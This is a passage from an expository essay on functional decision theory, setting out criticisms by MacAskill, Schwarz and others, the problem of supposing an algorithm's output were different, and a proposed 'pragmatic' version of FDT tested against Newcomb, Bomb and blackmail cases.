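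The critics still need to explain why people should care about policies. MacAskill distinguishes a standard for right action from a procedure for making decisions, just as checkmate determines who wins at chess but isn't a method of choosing moves. He suggests applying CDT to both acts and dispositions. One can then hold that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act, but that it is better to be a cooperative person if other people can tell what kind of person one is. This view easily accounts for Bomb and fits the advice CDT gives an AI's builders about blackmail.

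Schwarz would change what an agent wants and leave its decision theory alone. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will stay silent. He concedes that such agents would still take both of Newcomb's boxes. That matters little if predictors like Newcomb's hardly ever exist, but it matters a great deal in the asteroid case, where the agent already cares about everyone and takes both boxes for their sake.

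### Imagining a different output

The discussion so far assumes we can calculate what would happen if an algorithm had a different output. But what a given algorithm does with a given input is a mathematical fact. If it outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They draw the arrows in their examples themselves and leave open how an agent could discover where the arrows belong.

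Schwarz explains why this is more than a missing detail. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. On that model, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An agent could avoid this by refusing to draw some consequences, but it would then be certain of the basic facts of arithmetic while denying something they entail, so its credences would no longer obey the laws of probability. Schwarz therefore doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of Joyce's supports FDT as well as CDT, because the theorem assumes coherent credences.

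They reply that people already reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. An agent still deliberating is in a similar position because it does not yet know its own output. This helps, but not knowing its output gives the agent, by itself, only conditional credences, such as how likely box B is to be full given that the algorithm outputs "one box". Bentham's Bulldog points out that an agent relying on these would be following updateless EDT. If the Predictor merely checked for a gene correlated with two-boxing, the agent would one-box in the hope of not having the gene, a choice FDT is supposed to avoid.

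MacDermott and colleagues are less troubled by this result. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only in problems such as the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect are not well defined. Someone who wants an agent to one-box in the asteroid case could therefore use updateless EDT and avoid impossible suppositions, although the agent would still take the bomb.

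It is also hard to say when a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing in different notation if the sign means "positive" abroad, but different things if it means "negative". He infers that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, and so no fact about what FDT recommends, even when the Predictor simulates the agent. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both calculators work out the same sum and one then changes the sign, however anyone reads the display. That seems right about the calculators, but it is less clear what would count as a brain and a psychologist's notes about it running the same algorithm.

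Many predictors would not model the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a Predictor could do better than chance by asking where people come from. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the Predictor worked, and that if one gradually turned a crude indicator into a sophisticated simulation, FDT's advice would have to switch at some arbitrary point. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts the advice about nationality but denies any such jump. It argues that MacAskill has misunderstood FDT, because the predictor's sophistication is irrelevant and all that matters is whether the forecast and the choice depend on the same function. But without a definition of that dependence, nobody can tell which predictors meet this condition.

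Schwarz also has a case in which FDT seems to make its followers worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have children. A causal agent in his position stays childless and happy. One commenter objects that the father's reasoning needs a grandfather who reasoned the same way, and so on without end. Schwarz answers that he never meant the link to be certain, and that the example works as long as the father very likely used FDT.

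In July 2026 a defender of FDT proposed a "pragmatic" version that avoids defining sameness of algorithms in general. The agent starts with the act CDT recommends and that act's expected utility. It then looks for processes whose outputs match its own up to relabelling, as the foreign calculator's do. It searches by ordinary methods, such as comparing code, testing both processes on many inputs, and running randomized trials of a Predictor's record. For each possible match, it works out which way of responding would be best if the match is real, and allows for the chance that it isn't. It departs from CDT only if doing so has higher expected utility than the causal act.

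Suppose that a real match would make the forecast certain, and that a causal agent would otherwise expect to two-box. With the standard prizes, the pragmatic agent takes one box if it is slightly more than 0.1% confident of the match. In the asteroid case, it needs to be 10% confident. These thresholds are almost the same as those for a causal agent that suspects its choice determines what is in box B. The switch between one box and two also no longer seems mysterious, because it happens when the evidence for a useful match becomes strong enough. There can even be a second switch, since an agent clever enough to tell whether it was in the simulation would one-box there and take both boxes in reality.

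The pragmatic version makes FDT easier to use but leaves part of the original problem unsolved. To decide that a match is useful, the agent must still suppose that changing its own response would change the other process's response, even if that process finished long ago. A causal theorist who accepts test results showing that the two processes agree will still ask why the agent should treat the earlier process's response as up to it.

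The pragmatic version does not remove the Bomb problem either, because a simulation that errs only once in 10²⁴ times is as good a match as anyone could want. The version's proponent compares the predictor to hackers who lock a company's files only if they expect it to pay. A company that always refuses will hardly ever be attacked, so refusing is a good policy despite the rare mistaken attack. But refusing after a mistaken attack may also discourage the next hacker, whereas MacAskill's agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will learn that it refused to pay the $100.
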